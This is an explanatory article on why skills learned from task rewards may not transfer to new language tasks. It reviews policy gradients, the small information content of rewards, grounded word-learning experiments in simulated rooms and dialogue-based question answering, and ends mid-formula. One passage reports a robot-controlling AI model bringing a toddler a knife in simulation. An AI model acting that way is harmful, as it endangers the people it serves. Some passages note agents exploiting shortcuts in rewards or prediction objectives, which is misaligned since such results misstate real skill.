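# Why skills learned from task rewards may not carry over to new language tasks

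## What a task reward can and cannot teach about language

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Researchers have used RL to teach programs to follow instructions, answer questions and hold conversations, in many cases with a reward that depends only on whether the program completed a task. Programs trained this way often become very good at the tasks they practised, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also learn the language of those tasks well enough to use it elsewhere.

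### One instruction and its reward

Suppose a person tells a household robot in a simulated kitchen to "put the red mug in the sink". The robot's control program is the agent, and the kitchen, the objects in it and the person make up the environment. At each step the agent gets an observation (a camera image and the words of the instruction) and picks an action, such as turning left or closing its gripper. It picks actions using its policy, which is usually a neural network. The policy is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. One complete attempt is an episode, and its sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory. At the end the environment gives a task reward of 1 if the red mug is in the sink and 0 otherwise. The goal of learning is to find a policy that, in the words of the Stanford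 reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), "maximizes expected sum of rewards".

The reward depends on where the mug ends up. Words enter only as part of the agent's observations. Researchers hope the agent will ground them, meaning link "mug", "red" and "sink" to the right things, because doing so increases its reward.

How the reward changes the policy is a matter of one formula, the policy gradient. It gives the direction in which to nudge $\theta$ so that the expected reward $J$ goes up:

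$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the episodes that the current policy produces. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of an online course, derives the formula as follows. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of each one's probability times its reward, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which turns the sum back into an average over episodes. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into terms for how the kitchen behaves and terms for what the policy chose. The kitchen does not depend on $\theta$, so its terms drop out of the derivative. A programmer runs a batch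 of episodes, averages the expression in brackets, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of that average.

The update weights every action in an episode by the same $R$. If the robot knocks over a chair and then delivers the mug, the update makes both actions more likely, and only averaging over many episodes shows which one led to the reward. Standard refinements, such as counting only the rewards that come after an action or subtracting a prediction of the reward (a value function), reduce the noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

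If the robot never succeeds, $R$ is 0 in every episode, every term in the average is 0, and $\theta$ does not change. The robot may have looked at a thousand mugs along the way, but the formula makes no use of that. Giving a reward of −1 for each failure does not help. The probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so when every trajectory gets the same reward, the expected gradient is zero. The same is true of a policy that succeeds every time. Training for language models often makes this explicit. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of efficient ways to adjust large models, sampled 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. When all 32 fail, or all 32 succeed, every result is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

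Lucky successes can start the process, but they may be very rare. A robot that has six possible actions and needs one exact sequence of ten will produce it by chance about once in 60 million tries.

Transfer means that training improves performance outside the training tasks. An agent that never gets above zero in training has failed to learn, so a bad score in a new kitchen is not evidence about transfer. An agent fails to transfer when it does well in training but badly on a held-out test, whose items were kept out of training. The usual reason is overfitting, which means the agent has learned regularities that hold only in the training tasks. To show that the reward caused the overfitting, rather than a narrow kitchen environment, researchers have to keep the environment the same and change only the learning signal.

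### How reward could leave a skill narrow

A report of success or failure carries very little information. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the outcome of an episode is worth on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 at a success rate of 50% and falls towards 0 at either extreme. Suppose "mug" could name any of 1,000 kinds of object. A person who holds up a mug and says the word supplies about 10 bits in one go. An agent that guesses among the thousand, and hears only whether it guessed right, gets about 0.011 bits from its first guess.

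The gap is wider for language models, which first learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that each predicted token carries up to 16 bits of information early in training and perhaps 3 later on. A reasoning episode can run past 10,000 tokens and still yield at most one bit from its reward. Thinking Machines calculated that one of its mathematics runs, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, provided at most 320,000 bits. It also found that, under reward, training an add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all of an 8-billion-parameter model, as one would expect if there was little to store.

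Ord hypothesizes that the shortage will make models' skills narrow, with deep skill where developers train them and little elsewhere. His figures are upper bounds, and he grants that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum post. Millidge (2026) builds the opposing case on that last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, arguing that language models improve fast under reward, sometimes within ten updates, because the few bits it provides all concern the task, while next-token prediction spreads its many bits over everything in the text. But Millidge also argues that reward can only move a model a short way from where it starts, and that it cannot teach a model a language from scratch. Hermann, Hill and colleagues found a similar limit in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), where an agent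 trained on reward alone learned no words.

The small amount of information in a reward explains slow learning better than it explains narrow learning. Several policies may earn exactly the same reward, so even a billion badly chosen episodes can fail to separate a general rule from a special one, while a handful of well-chosen episodes can be enough. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), a proposal from Facebook's AI laboratory for teaching a machine through text, describes an example. A teacher tells the learner to move and look, then to move and look again. The second look reveals an apple, the learner gets its reward, and the teacher adds that this is called "find an apple". The learner could conclude that the phrase means "move and look until you see an apple" or "move and look, twice", since both fit what happened. The paper proposes teaching with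 sequences of different lengths, so that only the first reading keeps earning the reward.

When several policies earn the same reward, the one an agent learns depends on its network and on what it happens to try first. The gradient strengthens whatever behavior came before success, so a crude rule that works early gets stronger. Once that rule works every time, training no longer favors replacing it.

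Some words make no difference to the reward. If the kitchen holds only one mug, a policy that ignores "red" earns as much as one that understands it. Designers can prevent this through their choice of the other objects. Hermann and colleagues describe a room where the agent is told to pick the pink striped ladder and is penalized for picking a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair or a blue striped hairbrush. The agent needs "striped" to rule out the plain ladder and "ladder" to rule out the chair. It could still ignore "pink", because the room has only one striped ladder, so some other episode has to include a blue striped ladder to make "pink" matter.

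Some remarks do bear on the reward, but only indirectly. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I put the bowls away". A robot that is cleaning up should move on to the next job, while one that is serving dinner should fetch the bowls from the cupboard. Because the right action depends on the task, an agent that tries to connect words directly to rewarded actions finds only a weak correlation, even though the sentence makes clear where the bowls are.

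Finally, an agent may come to depend on features of its training environment that make tasks easier. In the environment Mikolov and colleagues describe, a learner told to "pick an object" can try the name of every object it knows until one command works. Wrong names get no response and only take time, so guessing works, but it would work much less well where mistakes do damage. The teacher also makes the task easier, because it is a script that has a short list of accepted replies and gives reward only for an exact match. In the earliest lessons the learner earns its reward by echoing commands, and Mikolov and colleagues say openly that this reward "is not tied to understanding what happened". Language-model agents can similarly come to depend on a printed list of available actions.

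### Red balls and blue boxes

In a small example that combines several of these mechanisms, every training episode shows a red ball and a blue box, and the instruction is either "pick the red ball" or "pick the blue box". A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so guessing scores 50%. Two tests then compare three policies on the new instruction "pick the red box".

| Policy | Training | Test with a red ball and a red box | Test with a red box and a blue box |
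|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the colour word | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Reads only the shape word | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reads both words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No amount of reward in training distinguishes the three policies. The policy that uses only the colour word scores perfectly in training but falls to chance when both objects are red. An agent can do worse than chance if it has grounded a word in the wrong feature. For example, if it has learned that "box" means "the blue thing" and is told to pick the box when the choice is a red box or a blue ball, it will take the ball every time and score 0%.

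Changing the rooms can fix this without changing the reward. If one training episode in ten shows a red ball and a red box, the policy that reads only the colour word earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, while the policy that reads both words earns 1, so the gradient can favour reading both. A policy that reads only the shape word still earns as much as one that reads both, until some episodes show two boxes of different colours.

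Replacing the reward but keeping the old rooms would not have the same effect. A network that learns to predict the instruction from a picture of the target can still get "box" right every time by checking for blue. If it also has to predict how the picture will change as the robot moves, it will learn what boxes look like from the side, which the colour-reading policy never needs, but it will have no more evidence that "box" refers to the shape rather than the colour. A poor score on the red box therefore doesn't prove that the reward caused the failure.

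### How far a skill can carry

Saying that a robot "generalises" can mean very different things, and it helps to rank them. Suppose the robot has trained on commands such as "put the red mug in the sink" and "put the blue plate on the table".

- New instances: the words and their combinations are familiar, but the mug is one the robot has never seen, or stands somewhere new.
- New word combinations: the robot knows "blue" from plates and "mug" from red mugs, and now hears "blue mug" for the first time.
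- New environments: the same requests come in another house, with a different layout, different obstacles, or different controls.
- New uses of language: someone tells the robot that the mugs are in the dishwasher, corrects it, or asks it a question, when all it ever heard in training was commands.

A good result at one level is no evidence of a good result at the next. A robot can handle "blue mug" perfectly and still be unable to use the news about the dishwasher. Mikolov and colleagues wanted tests at the higher levels: a teacher who speaks a new language, a different map, objects with unfamiliar uses, and new areas of activity such as buying and selling. They proposed counting how many new tasks a learner manages in a fixed time. This measures how quickly it learns, not how well it does at the first attempt, though an agent can show transfer in either way. Both measures need a comparison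 with an agent that lacked the training, because otherwise the tester may credit the training with something the agent could already do.

### Prediction error, to reduce or to seek

The main alternative to learning from task reward is learning by prediction. Prediction error is the gap between what an agent expected to observe and what it observed, but researchers use the term in two nearly opposite ways.

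Prediction error can serve as a loss, a quantity that training reduces. Lin and colleagues train a world model, the part of an agent that predicts how its surroundings will change, to reduce its errors in predicting future images, words and rewards. A robot that has heard "I put the bowls away" and then opens the cupboard can learn from seeing the bowls, whether or not it is rewarded for looking. The prediction objective needs no task reward, but learning which actions to take still does. In their system, a separate policy learns to collect reward in situations that the world model simulates.

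Prediction error can also serve as a reward. The agent then receives more reward when its forecast is wrong, so it learns to go where it cannot yet predict what will happen. This is one kind of intrinsic reward, which is computed from the learner's own state rather than from success at a task. Using the error as a loss makes the robot better at forecasting what is in the cupboard, while using it as a reward leads the robot to look for cupboards whose contents it cannot forecast. Many agents do both at once, and the reward for revisiting a cupboard shrinks as the forecasts improve.

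### Arguments old and new

The idea that reward teaches language is older than reward-trained language models. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated speech as behaviour that other people reinforce. On this account, a child who says "water" and gets water becomes more likely to say it again. In a long, critical review in 1959, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that reinforcement had a clear meaning in the laboratory, such as a food pellet after a lever press. He said Skinner had stretched the term to cover people who talk to themselves and authors who write for readers not yet born, until it explained nothing. Chomsky added that children pick up much of their language without anyone carefully rewarding them, and that they understand sentences they have never heard.

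The complaint about vagueness does not touch a task reward, which a programmer can print out and inspect. The observation about children does.

In 2015, Mikolov and colleagues proposed using reward to train a learner in a text-only world. A scripted teacher sets tasks, the environment answers commands, and the learner receives a reward of 1 or −1. Lessons build from repeating characters to carrying out orders that state only a goal. They wanted reward to become less frequent as the learner grew more capable, and wrote that "we expect the reward to become very sparse", because the learner will carry out long plans that bring reward only on completion. In the learner's "adulthood", people could stop giving reward altogether. They hoped that by then its policies would include something like curiosity, which would keep it acquiring skills for their own sake. They did not test this plan, in which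 the learner would master commands through reward before turning to large amounts of text. Developers of language models have since trained them on text first and used reward afterward.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect reward to play the larger part again. They want it to come from measurable consequences, such as exam results, error rates or a user's resting heart rate, whereas much current training relies on a person's judgement of an answer. They cite an argument that even one such signal "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence", since a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. The argument depends on that complexity, because in the room with the red ball and the blue box, the same goal requires only one colour word. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents, trained in simulators with a precise reward, "did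 not leap the gap" to open-ended problems. They expect the next ones to do better because they will act in the real world, among people and over long periods.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, sees a different weakness. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He was trying to explain why models that excel on hard tests would fix one bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first. He offered two possible explanations. The first, which he presented as the more whimsical, was that reward training perhaps makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". The second was that companies design their training environments with the published tests in mind. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then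 has a worse career than one who practised for 100.

According to Sutskever, the main strengths of training by prediction are that there is so much text and that nobody has to choose which tasks to include. He did not say that it generalises better than training by reward. He expects value functions to make reward training more efficient, but thinks the same results are possible without them, only more slowly. Patel suggested to him that developers can either keep adding environments until they cover everything they care about, or look for a method by which practice in one environment improves performance in another.

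## A simulated room where reward alone taught no words

In 2017, Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind placed an agent that knew no language in a simulated 3D room and rewarded it for carrying out written instructions. With reward as its only training signal, the agent learned none of the words. When the researchers also trained it to predict what it would see and read, it learned words and could follow some instructions that were not in its training.

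### Two objects and one word

The simplest task took place in one room with two objects. The agent started each episode at the same distance from both and received a one-word instruction that fitted only one of them. Forty of the 59 words in the vocabulary named shapes, such as "fork" or "zebra", and the rest described colour, surface pattern, relative size ("larger", "smaller") or relative shade ("lighter", "darker"). The agent earned a reward of 1 for walking to the right object and selecting it, and −1 for selecting the wrong one. If it had selected neither after 300 steps, a new episode began.

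The agent was a single neural network with four modules. The vision module turned each camera image into a list of numbers, and the language module did the same for the instruction. A mixing module joined the two lists end to end. The action module, which kept a memory of earlier steps, used the joined list to give each possible movement a probability and to estimate how much reward was still to come.

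All of these modules started untrained. Before it could use words, the agent had to learn that objects differ from walls and floors, how to look and move in the same direction, and that the right choice depends on the instruction as well as the image.

### Millions of episodes without learning

Hermann and colleagues trained each version of the agent 16 times, with randomly drawn training settings, and plotted the average of the best five runs. The version trained on reward alone "exhibited no learning", even after millions of episodes. They attributed this to the agent receiving a reward only when it selected an object, while the basic design made no use of the images at every step in between.

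The size of the rewards adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose the agent reaches some object in a fraction $q$ of its episodes, and a fraction $c$ of the objects it reaches are the right ones. Its average reward is then

$$J = q\,c - q\,(1-c) = q\,(2c-1).$$

An agent that knows no words picks the right object half the time, so $c = 1/2$ and $J = 0$, whatever $q$ is. Because wandering and walking up to objects yield the same expected reward, the reward doesn't encourage the agent to approach objects. It does encourage learning words, since $J$ rises at a rate of $2q$ as $c$ rises, but only weakly when the agent seldom reaches an object. The agent must therefore begin to learn words before approaching objects increases its expected reward, yet it learns words slowly until it approaches objects. Each success also involves only one of the 59 words.

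### Four things to predict

The researchers added four objectives, which trained the same network alongside the reward.

The first objective was to predict the next image, $v_{t+1}$, from the present image $v_t$ and the action $a_t$. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual images. The network therefore has to learn how the view changes when the agent turns or steps forward, and it gets feedback at every step, even if the agent never selects anything. This objective involves no words, so it can prepare the agent to learn the word "fork" but cannot teach the word's meaning. The network also predicts only one step ahead, and the agent does not use the predictions to plan or practise, as agents with a full world model can.

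Word prediction runs from image to language. The network looks at the present image and predicts the instruction $l$, and training reduces

$$-\log p(l \mid v_t),$$

which is large when the network gave the actual instruction a low probability. A room with the instruction "fork" always contains a fork, while the other object varies. Over many episodes, then, the word goes together with the sight of a fork, even if the agent never walks up to one. The signal is also richer than the reward. One word out of 59 equally likely ones carries up to $\log_2 59 \approx 5.9$ bits, whereas an episode that can end in a reward of 1, −1 or 0 carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$.

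Hermann and colleagues call this unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labels. But the environment generated each instruction to match the objects it had placed in the room, so the word worked much like a label on a photograph. A household robot that only overheard conversation would not hear words so neatly matched to the objects around it.

The other two objectives, reward prediction and value replay, came from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). In reward prediction, the network looks at a few recent observations and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the examples from stored experience so that half of them led to a reward, however rare rewards were. Value replay also uses stored experience, to give the network extra practice at estimating how much reward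 will follow. Both objectives help the network learn more from the same few rewards. Despite the "unsupervised" in the paper's title, they depend on the task reward, and without it the network would have nothing to predict.

The fastest learner in Hermann and colleagues' experiment combined all four objectives with the ordinary reward, so the experiment supports adding prediction to reward. It did not test an agent that learned language by prediction alone, and such an agent would still have needed something to make it walk to the fork.

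### What the full agent could do with new instructions

Hermann and colleagues tested generalisation using the agent with the added objectives. In one test, they trained it on single colour and shape words and on about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs, such as "blue ladder". The agent could then follow the remaining 10%, which it had not seen in training. It could also follow new pairs when it had been trained only on pairs and had to work out from them what each word contributed.

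The results for relative words were more mixed. After learning "larger" and "smaller" on some shapes, the agent applied them to new shapes almost perfectly. With "lighter" and "darker" on new colours, it did better than chance but made many more mistakes. The researchers suggested that a few examples may not be enough to work out what people mean by "lighter" from the red, green and blue values of pixels.

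They also measured how quickly the agent could learn 20 new shape words. An agent that already knew 20 other shapes learned them much faster than one that knew only two, although both had received the same amount of earlier training. An agent with no earlier training was the slowest. This is the kind of transfer that Mikolov and colleagues had wanted to measure.

Even with the added objectives, the agent could not learn to fetch a particular object from a particular room if it started on the full task. It needed a curriculum, a planned sequence of four lessons. Each lesson had a more complicated layout or a larger vocabulary than the last, and an agent could master it only after mastering the one before.

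These results cover new combinations and new objects, but only in surroundings much like those in training and with the same kind of command. They also can't be linked to the reward by comparison, because the agent trained on reward alone never learned the training task and so had no knowledge of words to transfer.

### Was the reward to blame?

Later that year, some of the same researchers got a different result in a nearly identical room, again with two objects and a one-word instruction. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), the agent had 56 words to learn and received a reward of 10 for the right object and −10 for the wrong one. With no objective besides this reward, it learned the words slowly at first, then much faster once it knew a few.

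Hill and colleagues found that reward prediction sped up learning but wasn't necessary. A curriculum also helped. They started an agent with 2 shape words, then expanded the set to 5, 10 and finally 40, each time waiting until it had mastered the smaller set. It learned all 40 sooner than an agent that was given all 40 from the start.

It is unclear why one reward-only agent learned and the other did not. An uninformed guess earned zero on average in both rooms, so that obstacle can slow learning but does not make it impossible. Hill and colleagues' rewards were ten times as large, their episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and their language module only had to look up a single word. Any of these differences might have mattered, or the 16 randomly drawn training settings might have missed a combination that worked. Hill and colleagues also reported their best five runs of 16, so neither paper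 shows how an ordinary run would turn out.

This agent did learn, so it gives some evidence about transfer. A version that had practised on 20 words learned new words faster than one that had practised on two. Reward alone had therefore taught the agent something that helped with words outside its first vocabulary.

Hill and colleagues also tested how an agent interprets an ambiguous word. During training, the made-up word "dax" always referred to a black pencil, so the agent could take it to mean either "black" or "pencil" and earn the same reward. They then offered it a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the black fork. The researchers attribute this to colour being directly available in the pixels, whereas shape has to be worked out. To get a marked preference for the pencil, they had to train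 an agent on 20 shape words and no colour words. As with the red ball and the blue box, the choice depended on the network's biases rather than the reward, and changing the training vocabulary reversed it even though the reward rule stayed the same.

The network's design can matter as much as the vocabulary. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) trained agents by reward alone in a 3D world based on the video game Doom. An agent received an instruction such as "Go to the green torch" and had to reach the right one of five objects within 30 steps. The researchers used 55 instructions for training and held back 15 that combined familiar words in new ways.

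They compared two ways of combining words and images. One joined the two lists of numbers end to end, as Hermann and colleagues had done. The other, gated attention, used the instruction to weight the maps produced by the vision module, each of which responds to some feature of the scene, such as greenness or the shape of a torch. The network uses the instruction to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each map, then multiplies the whole map by that number. Given "green torch", it can keep the maps for green and for torches while fading out the others. The table gives the success rates, first on training instructions and then on new ones.

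| Where the objects are | Lists joined end to end | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed places, all in view | 100%, then 80% | 100%, then 81% |
| Random places, all in view | 80%, then 54% | 89%, then 75% |
| Random places, perhaps out of view | 24%, then 12% | 83%, then 73% |

An agent that walks to one of the five objects at random would succeed 20% of the time. With gated attention, the same reward took the agent to 83% in the hardest setting. Anyone who had tried only the joined lists there might have concluded that reward cannot teach an agent these instructions, when the problem was the network. This weakness in the network does not fully explain the failure in Hermann and colleagues' room, since joined lists worked well when the objects were easy to find, and Hill and colleagues' successful agent used them too.

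Chaplot and colleagues' agents did somewhat worse on new combinations than on trained ones, by 10 percentage points with gated attention in the hardest setting. Some of what they learned was evidently tied to the training instructions. It is unclear whether the reward was responsible, because the researchers did not train a matching agent with a prediction objective. They did compare reward with imitation, in which an agent learns to copy a program that knows where everything is. In the hardest setting, the best imitator reached only 36% on training instructions and 29% on new ones. The researchers attributed this to exploration, since an agent that learns by trial and error sees far more of the map. Later experiments that varied the environment brought the gap for a reward-trained agent close to zero. In one test in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated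 Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), the agent scored 98% on trained colour-shape pairs and 97% on new ones.

### After pretrained language models

All of these agents started without knowing any words, a problem that developers can now avoid by starting from a model that has already learned language from text. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) describes an early example. Its agent processed instructions with BERT, a language model trained on text, and learned by reward to find and arrange everyday objects in a simulated room. The training commands came from fixed templates, but the agent then followed instructions that people had phrased in their own words, at a rate well above chance.

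Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describes a similar change in *SIMA 2* (2025). The team's first agent for video games had learned language from scratch and could only follow instructions within the vocabulary of its training data. The second starts from the company's Gemini model and carries out instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although its gameplay data were all in English.

By 2026 a general-purpose model could direct a humanoid robot around a kitchen with no training for that kitchen. In a demonstration in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person said they had forgotten some medicine and asked for it, and the robot used its stored images to work out where the medicine was.

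Such a model does not have to learn the word "medicine" from rewards, but it still has to connect words with what the camera shows and with movements that work. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes tests in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten kinds of task. Each model had five practice episodes per task and then faced new rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

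*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap between text and action. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on the same everyday situations, both as written descriptions and in a robot simulation. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of the situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. While controlling the robot, one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

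## Learning to answer questions by predicting the teacher's reply

Prediction helped Hermann and colleagues' agent, which also earned rewards. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) tested whether a learner could do without rewards if a teacher replied to it in words. When the teacher named the right answer after each mistake, a network that learned only to predict these replies could answer almost every question about a set of short stories. The same method often failed when the teacher said only yes or no.

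### The questions and the teacher

Weston used two sets of questions, bAbI and MovieQA. The bAbI stories describe a simulated world in simple sentences about who went where. In one story, John ends up in the bathroom, while Mary goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen. One sentence of the story is enough to answer a question such as "Where is Mary?" The network trained on 1,000 of these questions and was tested on 1,000 others. MovieQA has about 96,000 training questions about films, such as who directed one or what genre it belongs to, and about 85,000 facts for looking up the answers.

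Weston built ten versions of each set, and the versions differ mainly in how the teacher responds to an answer. In one version the teacher says only something like "Yes, that's right" or "No, that's incorrect". In others the teacher also gives the right answer, offers a hint ("No, they are downstairs") or cites the relevant sentence of the story. Most versions also reward correct answers with a signal separate from the words, much like a nod.

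Weston generated the answers in these conversations beforehand, using a program set to answer correctly 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. The network learned from these records, but what it learned could not affect which answers the teacher replied to, so this was not full reinforcement learning.

### Four ways to learn from a conversation

Imitation copies every recorded answer, right or wrong, while rewarded imitation copies only the answers that earned a reward. Weston describes rewarded imitation as the form policy gradient takes when the policy is fixed and each reward is either 1 or 0. Forward prediction ignores rewards and learns to predict the teacher's reply. The combined method trains one network with both rewarded imitation and forward prediction.

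All four use a memory network, which turns the question and each sentence of the story into a vector (a list of numbers). In a step called attention, the network compares the question with every sentence and averages the sentence vectors, giving the most weight to the best matches. A second round of attention produces a vector $u$ that combines the question with the relevant parts of the story. To answer, the network compares $u$ with the vector $y_i$ of each candidate answer and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$.

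Forward prediction adds some layers on top. They begin with another round of attention, this time over the candidate answers:

$$o=\sum_i p_i\,\big(y_i+\beta\,[a=y_i]\big)$$

Here $a$ is the student's recorded answer, and the square bracket equals 1 for that answer and 0 for all other candidates. The learned vector $\beta$ marks the student's answer. The result $o$ is therefore a weighted average of the candidates plus $\beta$ times the network's probability for $a$. The network combines $o$ with $u$ to score the possible replies, and training makes the teacher's actual reply more probable.

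After training, Weston removed the added layers. The remaining network still produces the probabilities $p_i$, so it can answer questions even though Weston never directly trained it to do so.

### Why predicting "No" takes knowledge of the answer

Suppose Mary is in the kitchen in the story, there are three candidate answers, and the teacher says only yes or no.

| Network | Probabilities for kitchen, bathroom, hallway | Marker if the student said "kitchen" | Marker if the student said "bathroom" |
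|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the story | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Ignores the story | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the network that uses the story, a large amount of marker goes with "Yes" and a small amount with "No", so the later layers can predict the reply. In the network that ignores the story, the amount of marker is the same for both replies. If the student is right half the time, the best this network can do is give each reply a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit per reply. A network that gives the actual reply a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.07 bits. Training therefore favours a network that works out where Mary is.

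Predicting yes or no only requires telling right answers from wrong ones. A network could give the kitchen, the correct answer, a probability of 0 and the other two rooms 0.5 each, and learn that a missing marker means "Yes". It would then predict every reply correctly while answering every question wrongly. Forward prediction gets no signal from yes-or-no replies that "yes" is the better one. Weston attributes the success of forward prediction with these replies to "a natural coherence to predicting true answers", which amounts to saying that the network learns the sensible solution more easily than the inverted one. A fuller reply favors the sensible solution even more. To predict "No, the answer is kitchen", the network has to produce the word "kitchen", and the most direct way to do that is to give that candidate a high probability.

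### Results with and without rewards

The table gives accuracy on new bAbI questions. The three figures in each cell are for recorded answers that were right 50%, 10% and 1% of the time. In the expert version, every recorded answer was right and the teacher did not reply.

| What the learner received | Rewarded imitation | Forward prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer named after mistakes, no rewards | 20, 22, 29% | 100, 98, 99% | 98, 99, 99% |
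| Right answer named after mistakes, with rewards | 99, 96, 92% | 99, 96, 99% | 99, 100, 98% |
| Yes or no only, with rewards | 99, 92, 91% | 93, 54, 30% | 99, 92, 96% |
| An expert's answers to copy, no replies | 100, 100, 100% | 23, 30, 29% | 99, 99, 100% |

The text-only version, which shows the most striking gap between rewarded imitation and prediction, is an unfair comparison because rewarded imitation had no rewarded answers to copy. It failed to learn the task in the first place, so the gap isn't evidence of a failure to transfer. When Weston added rewards and kept the teacher's words the same, rewarded imitation did nearly as well as prediction.

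Forward prediction also benefited from information that no reward contains, because the teacher's replies gave the right answers. With yes-or-no replies, its accuracy fell to 30% when the recorded answers were seldom right, probably because predicting "No" was then correct for almost any question and the network gained little from using the story. Hints such as "they are downstairs" raised accuracy to 97, 99 and 66%. With an expert to copy, forward prediction had no replies to predict and failed for the opposite reason to rewarded imitation.

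In another test of the yes-or-no version, Weston made the student's mistakes more predictable. The student was still right half the time, but half of its wrong answers were now "bathroom". Forward prediction dropped from 93% to 68%. The network could now correctly predict a "No" after "bathroom" in most cases without using the story, because this student so often gave that answer when it was wrong. A prediction objective can therefore reward a shortcut, just as a task reward can.

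On the harder film questions, combining the two signals worked better than using either alone. Averaged over the ten versions, the combined method scored 69, 60 and 50%, compared with 52, 38 and 34% for rewarded imitation and 52, 45 and 40% for forward prediction. Imitating an expert scored 80%.

All the test questions had the same form as the training questions, so these scores measure how well each method learned and handled new instances of that form. They don't show whether a network that learned by prediction would do better with a new kind of question, such as "Who is in the kitchen?"

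### When the learner's own answers count

In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, published later that year, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) had the network answer questions itself, starting from random weights. In one experiment, it answered a full set of bAbI questions, trained on the teacher's feedback, and then answered again. The teacher gave the right answer after a mistake and rewarded half of the correct answers.

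Forward prediction scored 99, 96 and 100% in the first three rounds, then 30, 100 and 29% in the next three. By the third round, the network answered so well that it rarely received a "No". It learned to predict the same reply whatever the question, which required no knowledge of the story, and its answers became mostly wrong. The wrong answers brought varied replies again, and the network recovered until the next collapse. Rewarded imitation did not collapse and rose from 74% to 98% over six rounds.

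Li and colleagues found several remedies. Training on equal numbers of the different kinds of reply kept forward prediction at 97% accuracy or higher. Giving random answers half the time also prevented a collapse, but giving them a quarter of the time did not. Adding rewarded imitation kept accuracy at 94% or higher. When the network updated after small batches of questions, rewarded imitation also needed some random answers, or the network could get stuck giving the same few answers.

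They then replaced the scripted teacher with people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. These workers wrote questions about films and replied to the network's answers in their own words. One wrote that "the question asked for a genre not name". After first learning from 1,000 questions with known answers, the network answered 33% of about 8,000 test questions correctly. It then answered 10,000 more questions, and the workers commented on its answers.

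Without any new rewards, rewarded imitation stayed at 33%, forward prediction reached 36%, and the combination reached 43%. When every correct answer earned a reward, rewarded imitation rose to 38%, slightly ahead of forward prediction, and the combination rose to 44%. Ordinary training on 5,000 questions with known answers also gave 43%, so the combination learned about as much from comments without new rewards as it would have from several thousand known answers. The content of the teacher's replies mattered here too. When scripted yes-or-no replies replaced the workers' comments, forward prediction alone scored 19%, below the network's starting point.

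### Language models that learn from replies

Modern language models can already interpret replies such as "No, that's incorrect." Developers can still train them to predict such replies, as several groups did in 2026.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, cite Weston's forward prediction and add it to reward. Their model, with 8 billion parameters, attempts a problem $x$ and produces an answer $y$. A much larger model writes a critique $c$. Training then maximises

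$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c\mid x,y)\big],$$

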